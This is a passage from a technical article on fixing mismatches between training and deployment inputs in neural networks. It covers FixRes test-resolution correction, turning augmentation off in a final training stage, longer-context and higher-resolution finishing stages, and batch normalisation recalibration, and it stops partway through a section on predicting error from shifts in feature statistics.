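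Most of the benefit of retraining comes from the classifier. At 384 pixels, also retraining the last batch normalisation layer adds 0.1 points, about as much as accuracy varies between repeated training runs. The gain is larger at sizes further from 224, at 0.5 points for 448 and 1.1 for 64. Preprocessing during retraining has a similarly small effect. Retraining both layers with training-style random crops gives 78.9% at 384 pixels and 78.0% at 448, compared with 79.0% and 78.4% in the table.

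Whether the last 0.6 points are worthwhile depends on the computing budget. A convolutional network's computation grows roughly with the number of pixels. An image of 288 pixels a side has 1.65 times as many pixels as one of 224, and an image of 384 has 2.94 times as many. Going from 224 to 288 therefore gains 1.4 points for about 65% more computation per image, with no retraining. Gaining the remaining 0.6 points requires retraining and going to 384, which takes nearly 80% more computation per image than 288. For many systems, 288 pixels without retraining will be the better choice.

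Retraining helps more when the test size is far from the training size, but it can't fully make up for a poorly chosen test size. A ResNet-50 trained at 128 pixels scored 75.7% at 224 pixels, and retraining raised this to 77.1%. At 448 pixels, retraining raised the score from 65.8% to 73.0%, which was still slightly below the 73.3% that the network scored at 128 pixels without retraining.

Larger networks also improved. PNASNet-5-Large, designed by automated search, rose from 82.7% at its training size of 331 pixels to 83.2% at 395 with no retraining. Retraining that also included its last three blocks raised it to 83.7% at 480 pixels. A ResNeXt-101 with 829 million parameters, pretrained on 940 million public images, went from 85.4% at 224 pixels to 86.4% at 320 after retraining.

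On seven datasets of birds, flowers, pets, cars and other finely divided classes, FixRes added between 0.2 and 1.3 points. Touvron and colleagues report only the combined gain, so the share due to retraining is unknown. The paper's abstract also mentions a ResNet-50 that reached 79.8% with FixRes. That network was trained with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one image into another. The published figure for a ResNet-50 trained this way is 78.4% at 224 pixels, so FixRes added 1.4 points, not the 2.8 that a comparison with 77.0% would suggest.

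### How brief the retraining is

Retraining takes sixty passes through ImageNet, half as many as the original training, but each pass is much faster because the software computes weight adjustments only for the last layers. Retraining at 224 pixels took 14.4 milliseconds per batch of 64 images to compute the predictions and 4.4 to compute the adjustments. Full training at 128 pixels took 12.8 and 29.0 milliseconds per batch of 32. Per image, retraining took less than a quarter of the time, even though the images were larger.

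Touvron and colleagues give the total for each combination in hours, as if everything had run on one graphics processor:

| Training size | Size in use | Retrained | Hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | no | 111.8 | 73.3% |
| 128 | 224 | yes | 124.1 | 77.1% |
| 224 | 224 | no | 133.9 | 77.0% |
| 224 | 288 | no | 133.9 | 78.4% |
| 224 | 384 | yes | 151.5 | 79.0% |
| 384 | 384 | no | 348.5 | 78.2% |

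The network trained at 128 pixels needed 12.3 more hours to match one trained at 224, but its total training time was still lower. The time saved is much greater for use at 384 pixels. Training at 224 and then retraining took less than half as long as training at 384 from the start, and the resulting network was 0.8 points more accurate. Someone who starts from a downloaded network only has to do the retraining, which took 17.6 hours at 384 pixels.

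Sixty passes may also be more than necessary, since Touvron and colleagues retrained PNASNet-5-Large for a single pass. An engineer who retrains only the classifier, without augmentation, can reduce computation further, because the frozen body produces the same features for an image on every pass. The engineer can compute those features once, store them as 2,048 numbers per image, and train the classifier on them.

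### Training on smaller images instead

When the image size at deployment can't change, the same calculation gives a better training size. To make the mean ratio equal to 1 with photographs resized to 256 pixels, the training crop should be 0.71 × 256, or about 181 pixels. Touvron and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained at 160 pixels scored 77.3% at 224, compared with 77.0% for one trained at 224. Retraining the network trained at 160 pixels raised its score to 77.6%.

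TorchVision's developers used smaller training images in the standard recipe for PyTorch's image library because they didn't want a second phase of training. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes a search over training sizes for a ResNet-50 that would run at 224 pixels. The best size was 176, close to the calculated 181. Using it made training 10% faster but raised accuracy by only 0.16 points. Deeper networks typically lost 0.1 to 0.2 points, so the developers call this part of the recipe optional.

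They then resized photographs to 232 pixels instead of 256 before taking the 224-pixel centre. Accuracy rose by 0.22 points, which they attribute to a mismatch like the one FixRes corrects. The formula for object size doesn't support that explanation. For a network trained at 176 pixels, the mean ratio is 1.03 with 256 and 0.93 with 232, so the change moved it further from 1. The gain more likely came from the central crop keeping 93% of the picture instead of 77%. The best size therefore has to be found by measuring accuracy, with the formula as a starting point.

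### FixEfficientNet and the choice of size on test images

In a 2020 follow-up, *FixEfficientNet*, Touvron and colleagues applied the method to EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B8. They compared the results on the usual ImageNet test photographs and on ImageNet-V2, the newer collection made to the same recipe. These are the scores for some of the networks trained without extra data:

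| Network | Image size in use | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 224 → 320 | 77.6% → 79.3% | 65.5% → 67.8% |
| B2 | 260 → 420 | 80.5% → 82.0% | 68.9% → 70.8% |
| B4 | 380 → 512 | 83.3% → 84.0% | 72.9% → 73.9% |
| B6 | 528 → 576 | 84.8% → 84.9% | 75.4% → 75.4% |
| B7 | 600 → 632 | 85.2% → 85.3% | 76.1% → 75.8% |
| B8 | 672 → 800 | 85.5% → 85.7% | 76.1% → 75.9% |

The small networks improved clearly on both collections. B0 gained more on the new photographs (2.3 points) than on the other collection (1.7). The method did almost nothing for the largest networks. Their images were already large, and B6 and B7 moved to sizes only 5% to 9% larger. The table doesn't separate the effect of the larger images from that of the retraining. Some of the improvement may come from label smoothing, which was added during retraining and trains the network to be less certain of its answers.

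The gains for B6 to B8 on ImageNet are 0.1 or 0.2 points, and Touvron and colleagues put the variation between repeated training runs at about 0.1. On ImageNet-V2, B7 classifies 30 fewer of the 10,000 photographs correctly, and B8 classifies 20 fewer. Neither dataset gives good evidence that the method helped or harmed these networks.

Small gains on ImageNet deserve extra suspicion because researchers tend to choose their settings on the same 50,000 validation photographs they use to report accuracy. They do this because the correct answers for the competition's original test set are not available. If someone tries eight image sizes and reports the best, part of that size's lead may be luck with those photographs. Touvron and colleagues call choosing settings this way illegitimate, though widespread, and also tested on ImageNet-V2 as a check.

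They found signs of such overfitting in networks that others had trained. One group of EfficientNets had learned from 300 million additional unlabelled images, which their developers had selected with the help of the validation photographs. A ResNeXt treated with FixRes matched the B3 network of that group on ImageNet but beat it by 0.7 points on ImageNet-V2. Touvron and colleagues conclude that FixRes neither adds to overfitting nor removes it. The overfitting is too small to explain the 1.4 points that a ResNet-50 gained from larger images, but it could easily produce a gain of 0.1.

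An engineer can avoid the problem by splitting the validation images. The TorchVision developers chose the value 232 using one half and confirmed it on the other.

In the follow-up, retraining also let the largest network, EfficientNet-L2, match its earlier accuracy on smaller images. Its developers trained it at 475 pixels and ran it at 800, where it scored 88.4%. After retraining, it scored 88.5% at 600 pixels. The 0.1-point gain means little, but the smaller images have 44% fewer pixels, so the retrained network should need much less computation to run.

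### Vision transformers

Vision transformers respond differently to larger images. Their patches keep a fixed size, usually 16 pixels a side, so a larger image means more patches, not just a larger grid at the end. Standard versions also have no batch normalisation layer to retrain. In *Spread Too Thin*, Bruce (2026) tested 11 public vision transformers, without retraining, on images with up to 16 times as many patches as they were trained on. Seven gained accuracy at twice as many patches, but all 11 lost accuracy at 16 times as many, with the small transformer DeiT-S falling from 79.9% to 41.2%.

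Bruce prepared the larger images in two ways. One enlarged the finished 224-pixel crop, which adds patches but no detail. The other started again from the original photograph, which usually contains more detail. These are the scores for four of the networks at 320 pixels, about twice the number of patches:

| Network | 224 pixels | 320, enlarged crop | 320, from the original | 320, from the original, attention rescaled |
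|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 78.7% | 79.6% | 80.3% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 80.9% | 82.0% | 82.5% |
| DeiT III-B | 83.8% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| AugReg ViT-S | 81.4% | 80.6% | 81.7% | 82.0% |

Enlarging the crop made the objects bigger, but all four networks lost accuracy. The added detail recovered about one point in each. So for these transformers, correcting object size does not make up for the disturbance that extra patches cause. The ResNet-50 experiments did not separate the effects of size and detail, so some of ResNet-50's 1.4-point gain may also come from detail.

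The extra patches disturb a part of the network called attention, in which each patch collects information from all the others. The network gives every patch a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. With more patches, the same total weight spreads more thinly, and the important patches receive less of it. Bruce's remedy multiplies every score by

λ = ln N / ln M

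where N is the number of patches in use and M the number in training, each including the extra tokens that the network adds. For a 224-pixel image M is 197, and for a 320-pixel image N is 401, so λ is about 1.13. The change needs no training and no labels.

The remedy added 0.1 to 0.7 points at 320 pixels (last column of the table). With 16 times as many patches, it added as much as 21.9 points, but no network regained the accuracy it had at the training size. The remedy can also reduce accuracy, as it did on enlarged crops of 896 pixels, where AugReg2 ViT-B lost 0.8 points with λ. A multiplier of 1.2, chosen on labelled images, added about 6 points there. Bruce recommends choosing the multiplier on labelled images when a few thousand of the right size are available.

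Retraining the classifier works for transformers too, at least for those already trained on large images. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports tests of DINOv2 and DINOv3, two families of networks that learned general features from unlabeled images. The researchers froze each network and trained a new classifier for each image size. The smallest DINOv3 scored 77.3% at 256 pixels, 78.8% at 512 and 78.6% at 768. The large DINOv2's score changed even less, from 84.6% at 252 pixels to 84.4% at 770.

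None of these networks collapsed as DeiT-S did, but the new classifiers may not be the reason. Part of DINOv2's training used images of up to 518 pixels, so the larger test images differed less from those its frozen layers were trained on. A fair test would take a transformer trained only at 224 pixels and compare its scores at each larger size before and after retraining the classifier, as Touvron and colleagues did for ResNet-50.

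## Ending training on inputs like those in deployment

FixRes adapts a network after its main training has finished. Developers who train their own models can plan for such a correction from the start. They do most of the training on small images or short texts, which save computation, or on heavily augmented data, which adds variety to a limited dataset. This leaves the model fitted to inputs it won't receive in deployment, so they finish with a shorter stage on inputs like those it will receive, which corrects at least part of the mismatch.

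### Switching off augmentation

Some kinds of augmentation produce images that no camera would. Mixup blends two photographs pixel by pixel and their labels in the same proportion, so an image's label might be 70% cat and 30% dog. AutoAugment applies sequences of distortions that an automated search selected. In *Data Augmentation Revisited*, He, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers with such methods and switched them off at the end. On CIFAR-100, they trained PreActResNet-18, a small ResNet variant, for 400 passes with heavy augmentation and then 50 without it, keeping random crops and flips on throughout.

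Their reasoning starts from a standard bound on a classifier's expected loss:

R ≤ R̂ + O(((V − log δ) / (M × N))^α) + ε

Here R is the expected loss on ordinary images, and R̂ is the average loss on the ordinary training images. N is the number of training images, M is the factor by which augmentation multiplies them, and V measures how flexible the model is. The bound fails with probability at most δ, and α lies between ½ and 1. The last term, ε, accounts for the mismatch between ordinary and augmented images, which He and colleagues assume is small.

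Augmentation increases M and so shrinks the middle term. But R̂ is the loss on unaltered images, while training with augmentation minimises the loss on altered ones. A final stage without augmentation can lower R̂ directly, as long as it doesn't undo the benefit of augmentation. In the bound, altered copies of a photograph also count as if they were independent, so the bound motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works.

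For Mixup, the measured losses fit this argument. After 400 passes, PreActResNet-18 had an average loss of 1.356 on blended images and 0.098 on ordinary training images. The last 50 passes cut the loss on ordinary images to 0.0024, and test accuracy rose from 78.95% to 80.85%. The AutoAugment results fit less well, because the loss on ordinary images was already 0.0009 and fell only to 0.0008, yet accuracy still rose by 0.76 percentage points. A lower training loss can't be the only reason the final stage helps.

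These are the test accuracies before and after the final stage. Manifold Mixup blends features at a randomly chosen layer instead of always blending pixels.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 78.95% → 80.85% | 82.11% → 84.25% | 77.26% → 77.65% |
| Manifold Mixup | 80.19% → 81.39% | 83.02% → 84.77% | not tested |
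| CutMix | 79.75% → 80.46% | 82.75% → 83.40% | not tested |
| AutoAugment | 79.33% → 80.09% | 83.85% → 85.24% | 77.83% → 77.98% |

The ImageNet gains are small, and the gain with AutoAugment barely exceeds the variation between repeated training runs. The final stage on ImageNet also kept the usual random crops, so the mismatch in object size remained. For a ResNet-50, moving to larger images helped more than leaving Mixup out of the last passes.

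The final stage lengthens training, which could itself raise accuracy. But training PreActResNet-18 longer with AutoAugment lowered its accuracy, to 78.16% after 1,000 passes. Another 200 passes without AutoAugment then raised it to 80.38%. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, He and colleagues also compared training runs of equal length. A network designed by automated search scored 97.81% after 600 passes with AutoAugment and 97.97% when the last 50 of those passes omitted it, a difference of only 16 test images in 10,000.

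The final stage had its largest effect when He and colleagues reused the ImageNet networks as starting points for an object detector. A detector built from a ResNet-50 trained with ordinary augmentation reached a mean average precision of 72.0 on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with marked objects. One built from the Mixup network reached only 67.4, although Mixup had improved accuracy on ImageNet. The final stage raised that to 73.3. AutoAugment showed the same pattern, with 70.5 before the final stage and 73.1 after. He and colleagues suggest that augmentation designed for classification trains a network to discard information about where objects are, and that the final stage restores it.

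Detectors can also train with heavy augmentation. Mosaic, a common method, stitches four training pictures into one. *YOLOX* (2021) describes a detector trained for 300 passes through COCO, a standard detection dataset, with Mosaic and Mixup switched off for the last 15. It reached an average precision of 42.0%, but that score reflects the combined effect of using the augmentation and then switching it off.

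*RTMDet* (2022) compares two versions of another detector, each trained for 300 passes through the data. One used Mosaic and Mixup throughout, and the other replaced them with random resizing and cropping for the last 20 passes. The switch raised the small model's average precision from 41.9% to 43.9% and the large model's from 49.8% to 51.3%. Longer training cannot explain these gains, because both versions trained for the same number of passes.

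The practice is still in use. *Numbat* (2026), a machine-learning software stack, includes a recipe for training a YOLO-family detector that turns Mosaic off for the last 10 of 500 passes. Its developers list this among the behaviours that the reference software hard-codes instead of offering as settings, so anyone who copies only the settings to other software could lose the final stage without noticing.

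### Larger images in the last stage

Developers of large vision models often train on small images and finish on bigger ones. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) cites FixRes for this step. Its largest network, a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on unlabelled images for 1 million steps, with main crops of 256 pixels a side. It then trained for another 10,000 steps on main crops of 512 or 768 pixels and smaller crops of 112 to 336. This high-resolution stage continued the unsupervised training and mixed several sizes, whereas FixRes fits a classifier for one chosen size.

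Local features needed protection during this stage. A network like DINOv3 produces features for the image as a whole and for every patch, and a task such as segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel, depends on the patch features. During the long main training, DINOv3's segmentation score began to fall after about 200,000 steps while its classification accuracy kept rising. Siméoni and colleagues therefore added a loss that they call Gram anchoring:

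L = ‖X Xᵀ − Y Yᵀ‖²

X holds the patch features of the network in training, one row per patch, and Y holds those of a reference copy with good local features. Each row is scaled to length 1, so each entry of X Xᵀ is the cosine similarity of two patches, which is higher when their features are more alike. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of X Xᵀ and Y Yᵀ. The features can change as long as patches that resembled each other still do.

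In a test before the high-resolution stage, Gram anchoring raised the segmentation score on the ADE20K dataset from 50.3 to 55.7 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 88.2% to 88.0%. Siméoni and colleagues found anchoring essential in the high-resolution stage, because performance on local tasks fell significantly without it. The smaller DINOv3 networks, which learned by imitating the large one and had shown no such decline in their patch features, went through the same stage without anchoring.

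The high-resolution stage slightly improved the large network's results on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, accuracy fell slightly for small images and rose for large ones. Segmentation and video object tracking improved more, and their scores kept rising as images got larger. The stage probably also helps explain why the smallest DINOv3 network, with a new classifier for each image size, scored almost the same at 512 and 768 pixels.

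Ordinary classifiers can also gain from such a stage. In *Norm or Direction?*, Yu and Park (2026) fine-tuned two small networks, originally trained at 224 pixels, for 30 passes at 768 pixels. VMamba-T's ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.4%, and MambaOut-T's from 81.5% to 83.3%. FixRes gained about the same 2 points for a ResNet-50 at 384 pixels, with a quarter as many pixels to process per image. Yu and Park's results don't separate the effect of larger images from that of 30 more passes.

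### Finishing at native resolution

Some newer models finish training on images in their original proportions instead of square crops. In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained GenLIP, a family of image encoders that supply visual features to language models. Each encoder first learned to predict captions on 8 billion samples, with images at 224 by 224 pixels. It then made one pass through 39 million samples with images in their original proportions, resized to between 16 and 1,024 patches. This final stage had 0.5% as many samples as the first, but about 2% as many tokens (image patches and pieces of text) because its samples were longer.

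The table shows scores before and after this stage. The second column averages 14 tests of question answering, reading and captioning, in which a language model used the frozen encoder's features. One of them, OCRBench, tests reading text in images.

| Encoder | Average of 14 tests | OCRBench | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenLIP-L, 0.3 billion parameters | 55.2 → 61.5 | 28.9 → 51.1 | 83.8% → 82.8% |
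| GenLIP-So, 0.4 billion | 58.9 → 62.6 | 39.2 → 51.5 | 84.3% → 83.1% |
| GenLIP-g, 1.1 billion | 60.0 → 65.2 | 42.5 → 55.6 | 85.2% → 83.0% |

The final stage helped most with reading, where small images lose the detail that matters. It also lowered ImageNet accuracy for all three encoders, with the largest encoder losing the most. But Fang and colleagues also switched to longer, more detailed captions, so image size alone may not explain either the gains or the losses.

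*TuringViT* (2026), an image encoder from the carmaker Xpeng, trains on varied image sizes much earlier. During its main training on image-text pairs, the longer side of each image is between 256 and 512 pixels. A further stage uses native resolution where possible. This stage is not brief, since it covers 850 million samples and took 12,288 GPU-hours, compared with 30,720 for the stage before.

The TuringViT paper argues that varying image sizes throughout training reduces the need for later adaptation. In a smaller experiment with 25 million image-text pairs, adding varied sizes raised average accuracy on six ImageNet-style tests from 60.7% to 73.5%. Some of that gain may come from larger images and the extra computation they require. The experiment supports varying image sizes early, but it doesn't measure what the native-resolution stage adds.

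### Short texts first, long texts later

Developers of language models also tend to start with short inputs, because the computation required for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length. A model trained on texts of up to 2,000 tokens has not been trained on position 8,000, and its predictions there can be very poor. Position interpolation scales the positions in longer texts down to the range used in training. For texts four times as long, the software divides every position by 4, so position 8,000 becomes 2,000 and position 6 becomes 1.5. Neighbouring tokens are then 0.25 apart instead of 1, and the model needs some training to adjust to the closer spacing.

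In DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues similarly give patches coordinates between −1 and 1 whatever the image size, so neighbouring patches are 0.125 apart in a 256-pixel image and 0.0625 apart in a 512-pixel one. During training they also randomly stretch or shrink this range by up to a factor of two, which exposes the network to other spacings.

Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*, extended LLaMA language models from 2,048 tokens to as many as 32,768 with at most 1,000 training steps. The extended models became slightly worse at predicting texts that fit within the original limit. Chen and colleagues had expected this, because those texts occupy a narrower range of positions after the extension.

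Later extension stages used far more text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes 1,000 steps on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on texts of up to 128,000, with each step processing about 63 million tokens. For DeepSeek-V3.1, released in August 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek lengthened the two stages to 630 billion and 209 billion tokens, roughly ten and three times as many as before.

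A model that accepts a long text may still use it badly. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, found that models answered questions better when the relevant passage was near the start or end of the input than when it was in the middle. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, tested 17 models advertised as handling at least 32,000 tokens, and only about half performed satisfactorily at that length. Many of them could find a single hidden sentence almost perfectly. Newer models may do better, but an engineer who extends a model's input length should test it on tasks that combine information from several places as well as on simple retrieval.

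### When to switch, for how long and at what learning rate

Accuracy during training with augmentation is a poor guide to when to turn the augmentation off. He et al. trained WideResNet-28-10 with AutoAugment for either 200 or 400 passes over the training data and got almost the same accuracy, 83.73% and 83.85%. After 50 passes without AutoAugment, the scores were 84.06% and 85.24%, so most of the benefit of the longer training appeared only after the switch. Running the final stage from both stopping points and comparing the results is therefore a better way to choose between them. The switch can be abrupt, since reducing the augmentation gradually made no significant difference.

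The final stage took between 2% and 7% of the passes for the three detectors, and 11% for PreActResNet-18. A single pass can be enough when the change disturbs the network only a little. In *Accelerating Vision Transformers with Adaptive Patch Sizes*, Choudhury, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed trained transformers to use large patches for plain areas of an image and small ones for detailed areas. They added a layer that combines the details within large patches and set its weights to zero, so it had no effect at first. After one pass of fine-tuning, the largest network scored 88.4% on 336-pixel images, compared with 88.5% before the change, and processed 50% more images per second.

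A low learning rate is the safer starting point because an engineer can raise it if the scores on deployment-like inputs barely move. He and colleagues kept PreActResNet-18 at 0.001, the last and lowest rate of its main training, which had started at 0.1. *TuringViT* similarly used a peak rate of 0.000005 in the native-resolution stage, just below the 0.000006 at which the previous stage had ended. GenLIP's final stage peaked at 0.0001, 100 times the rate at which its first stage had ended. The model lost up to 2.2 points on ImageNet, though the new captions may have caused that loss instead of the higher rate.

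The final stage can make a model worse on the inputs it handled before, a milder form of the forgetting that fine-tuning on new data can cause. An engineer can detect this by scoring the model before and after the stage, on inputs prepared as in earlier training and as in deployment, and checking each test and image size separately. GenLIP-g's average over 14 tests rose by 5.2 while its ImageNet accuracy fell, and DINOv3's small loss on ObjectNet appeared only for small images.

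If the deployed system will still receive the old kind of input, the engineer can mix some of it into the final stage of training. The smaller TuringViT, whose last stage added video, scored 75.7% on ObjectNet before that stage, 77.6% after training on video alone and 79.7% after training on video and images together. Its ImageNet accuracy barely changed, at 83.2%, 83.0% and 83.1%. If accuracy on the old inputs falls despite mixing, the engineer can keep the earlier weights and use them for those inputs.

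## Re-estimating normalisation statistics from unlabelled inputs

Most of the repairs so far retrain at least part of a network, whereas recalibration replaces only its stored batch normalisation statistics. A hundred unlabelled images are often enough to estimate the new statistics. Recalibration raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on artificially corrupted photographs by more than 11 points, but for some other shifts it did not help or made the network worse.

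### Recomputing stale averages on source data

The simplest use of recalibration involves no deployment inputs. To replace stale moving averages, Wu and Johnson use a procedure called PreciseBN:

1. Freeze the weights.
2. Pick 1,000 to 10,000 training images at random and divide them into batches of at least 100.
3. Run the batches through the network with the batch normalisation layers in training mode, so that each layer normalises with the current batch's statistics. Record the mean and variance at every layer.
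4. Combine the records from all the batches and store the result.

With mᵢ and vᵢ for the mean and variance of batch i, step 4 computes

stored mean = average of mᵢ

stored variance = average of (vᵢ + mᵢ²) − (average of mᵢ)²

The stored variance includes variation between batches as well as within them. Two batches with means 1 and 3 and a variance of 1 each give a combined mean of 2 and a variance of 2 (the mean square, 6, minus the squared mean, 4), whereas averaging the two variances would give 1. Wu and Johnson found that other ways of combining the records worked about as well, probably because large random batches have nearly equal means.

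Beyond 1,000 images, a larger sample adds little. A fully trained ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.57% with statistics from 1,000 images and 23.54% with 10,000. Batch size can matter more. For the network that had normalised over two images at a time, recomputing in batches of two lowered the error rate only from 35.5% to 34.4%, while batches of ten gave 32.3% and batches of 100 gave 32.0%. In a small batch, each layer's statistics are noisy. The noise alters the features used to compute the next layer's statistics, so the errors build up with depth.

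Recalibration can use large batches because it computes no gradients and so needs much less memory. Wu and Johnson estimate that recalibrating after every pass through ImageNet would add only about 0.5% to the computation needed for training.

They list other changes besides switching off dropout that call for recalibration. Some developers average the weights from several points in training, and none of the stored statistics describe the resulting network's features. Quantisation, which rounds a network's numbers to fewer bits for deployment, also shifts the features.

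Recalibration did not correct the mismatch from random cropping. When Wu and Johnson recomputed a ResNet-50's statistics on ImageNet's test images, using ordinary test preprocessing, the error rate rose from 23.4% to 23.8%. The statistics came from the test images themselves, so they were not out of date. Wu and Johnson suspect that the new statistics no longer matched the weights, which the network had learned on augmented images.

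### Recalibrating on deployment inputs

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation*, instead computed the statistics from deployment inputs, a method they named AdaBN. The idea came from an experiment with two photograph collections that share the same classes, one of them gathered through Bing's image search. They ran batches of 64 images from each collection through a trained network. A linear classifier could identify almost perfectly which collection a batch came from, using the means and variances in a single layer. They hypothesised that the weights hold what a network has learned about the classes, while the statistics reflect the kind of image, so new statistics might be enough to adapt the network to a new kind of image.

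AdaBN's results varied widely. Li and colleagues trained a network to mark clouds in pictures from one satellite and tested it on pictures from two others, whose sensors produce different colours and textures. AdaBN raised the overlap between marked and true cloud areas from 39.0% to 64.5% for one satellite and from 14.5% to 29.7% for the other. On Office-31, a set of photographs of office objects from Amazon listings, a webcam and a better camera, average accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 76.7%, and it fell slightly for three of the six pairings of training and test sources. A different sensor changes every picture in much the same way, but product and webcam photographs probably also differ in background and composition, which new means and variances cannot correct.

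Developers who expect several kinds of input can prepare for AdaBN by filling each training batch from a single source. *RxRx1* (2023), a dataset of microscope images from many experiments, includes this approach among its methods for removing differences between experiments.

Normalising groups separately after a network has trained on them together can severely reduce its accuracy. Wu and Johnson tested this in an object detector that processes features at five scales in one of its parts. After training with statistics shared across scales, the detector had an average precision of 39.1 with shared stored statistics and 2.1 with separate stored statistics for each scale. The differences between scales presumably carried information that the network used. AdaBN can therefore help only where the difference between source and deployment inputs is irrelevant to the answer.

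### Mixing stored and new statistics

A handful of images gives poor estimates of a mean and variance. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend the new estimates with the stored values:

μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

σ² = N/(N + n) · σₛ² + n/(N + n) · σₜ²

The subscript s marks the values stored from the source data, and t marks the estimates from n deployment images. The engineer chooses N, which is the number of images the stored values count as, not the size of the training set. Setting N to 0 discards the stored values, and with a very large N the new images have almost no effect.

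Suppose N is 16 and n is 8, so the stored values get two thirds of the weight. If the stored mean is 0 and the stored variance 1, and the new images have mean 3 and variance 4, then

μ = 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 3 = 1

σ² = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2

Normalising the new images' feature with the stored values would give it a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, while using the blend brings both to about 1.4. The blend therefore corrects part of the shift without relying entirely on estimates from eight images.

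This table shows a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C for different choices of n and N. The network's mCE without recalibration is 76.7.

| New images (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

Even one image helps if the stored values have enough weight, because each feature has a value at many positions in the image. With N at 0, which ignores the stored values, the network needs about eight images to do better than without recalibration. Schneider and colleagues recommend an N between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 images, and dropping the stored values when there are 100 or more. The table suggests that keeping some weight on the stored values still helps slightly at 128 images.

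The engineer should switch only the batch normalisation layers to training mode, since switching the whole network would also turn on dropout. Saving a copy of the stored averages first is also wise, since training mode can overwrite them.

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, computed the normalisation statistics on the first batch of 500 images and reused them for all later batches, so that later predictions did not depend on the other images in their batch. The results were only marginally worse than when the statistics were recomputed for each batch.

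When images arrive one at a time, the software can keep a moving average of the statistics over the deployment inputs. Schneider and colleagues found that this worked nearly as well as recalibrating on the full dataset, and that the average can give older images less weight if conditions drift. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes a similar method, MixNorm, which estimates statistics for each image and refines them with an average over earlier ones.

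Some object detectors get a large batch from a single image, because their last stage classifies hundreds of regions in it. Wu and Johnson trained such a detector with one image per graphics processor and got an average precision of 30.7 with stored statistics. Normalising over the regions of each test image raised it to 41.5.

### Gains on corrupted images

Schneider and colleagues recalibrated a ResNet-50 separately for each corruption and severity in ImageNet-C, using all 50,000 images. Its mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. They also tested the 25 ImageNet networks from a standard software library, and the mCE typically fell by about 10 points.

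Recalibration also helped networks already trained to resist corruption. It lowered the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained with two strong augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, from 53.6 to 45.4 and raised its accuracy from 58.1% to 64.5%.

In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues got most of the gain with only 32 images, which raised an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy to 48.7%. Replacing only the means gave 37.2% and only the variances 34.2%, both worse than leaving the network unchanged. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the small CIFAR-10 images, a 20-layer network did best with only new variances (79.3%, compared with 73.0% for both and 68.2% for neither). Replacing both is the safer default for large photographs.

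Most of the benefit comes from recalibrating the early layers. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C scored 74.0% without recalibration, 83.7% with new statistics in the first third of its layers and 74.5% with new statistics in the last third. Replacing all of them gave 83.1%. Nado and colleagues found that new statistics in the last normalisation layer alone made a network's probabilities less accurate than keeping the stored statistics did. By that point, the features have passed through many layers that used the wrong statistics. Touvron and colleagues met a similar limit in FixRes when they tried to match feature distributions just before the classifier.

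Averages over many corruptions can hide losses on individual ones. The table shows Benz and colleagues' accuracies for the 20-layer network at medium severity. The last column gives the accuracy of the same kind of network trained on the corruption being tested, which is a rough upper limit.

| Corruption | Stored statistics | Recalibrated | Trained on the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
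| Glass blur | 51.2% | 62.5% | 87.6% |
| Brightness | 90.4% | 82.6% | 91.6% |
| Snow | 76.7% | 70.4% | 90.0% |
| JPEG compression | 76.1% | 68.8% | 86.4% |

Recalibration recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise. Benz and colleagues point out that it reduced accuracy where the network was already close to the upper limit. That is consistent with the result for brightness, but on snow, accuracy was 13 points below the limit and recalibration still lowered it by 6. Noisy estimates from only 32 images may explain some of the losses, since Schneider and colleagues used the full test sets with a ResNet-50 and saw improvement on all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

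The new statistics suit only the condition they came from. Wu and Johnson recalibrated a ResNet-50 on 1,000 low-contrast images, which cut its error on other low-contrast images from 40.8% to 33.1% but raised its error on ordinary photographs from 23.4% to 39.7%. A camera system that works in both clear weather and fog would therefore need separate statistics for each and a way to choose between them.

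### Estimating the error from the change in statistics

Schneider and colleagues also used the statistics to predict how many mistakes a network would make on a new corruption. They measured how far each feature had moved with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much one distribution has to move and stretch to become another. For a single feature, with both distributions treated as bell curves, the squared distance relative to the source variance is

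d² = ((μₜ − μₛ)² + (σₜ − σₛ)²) / σₛ²

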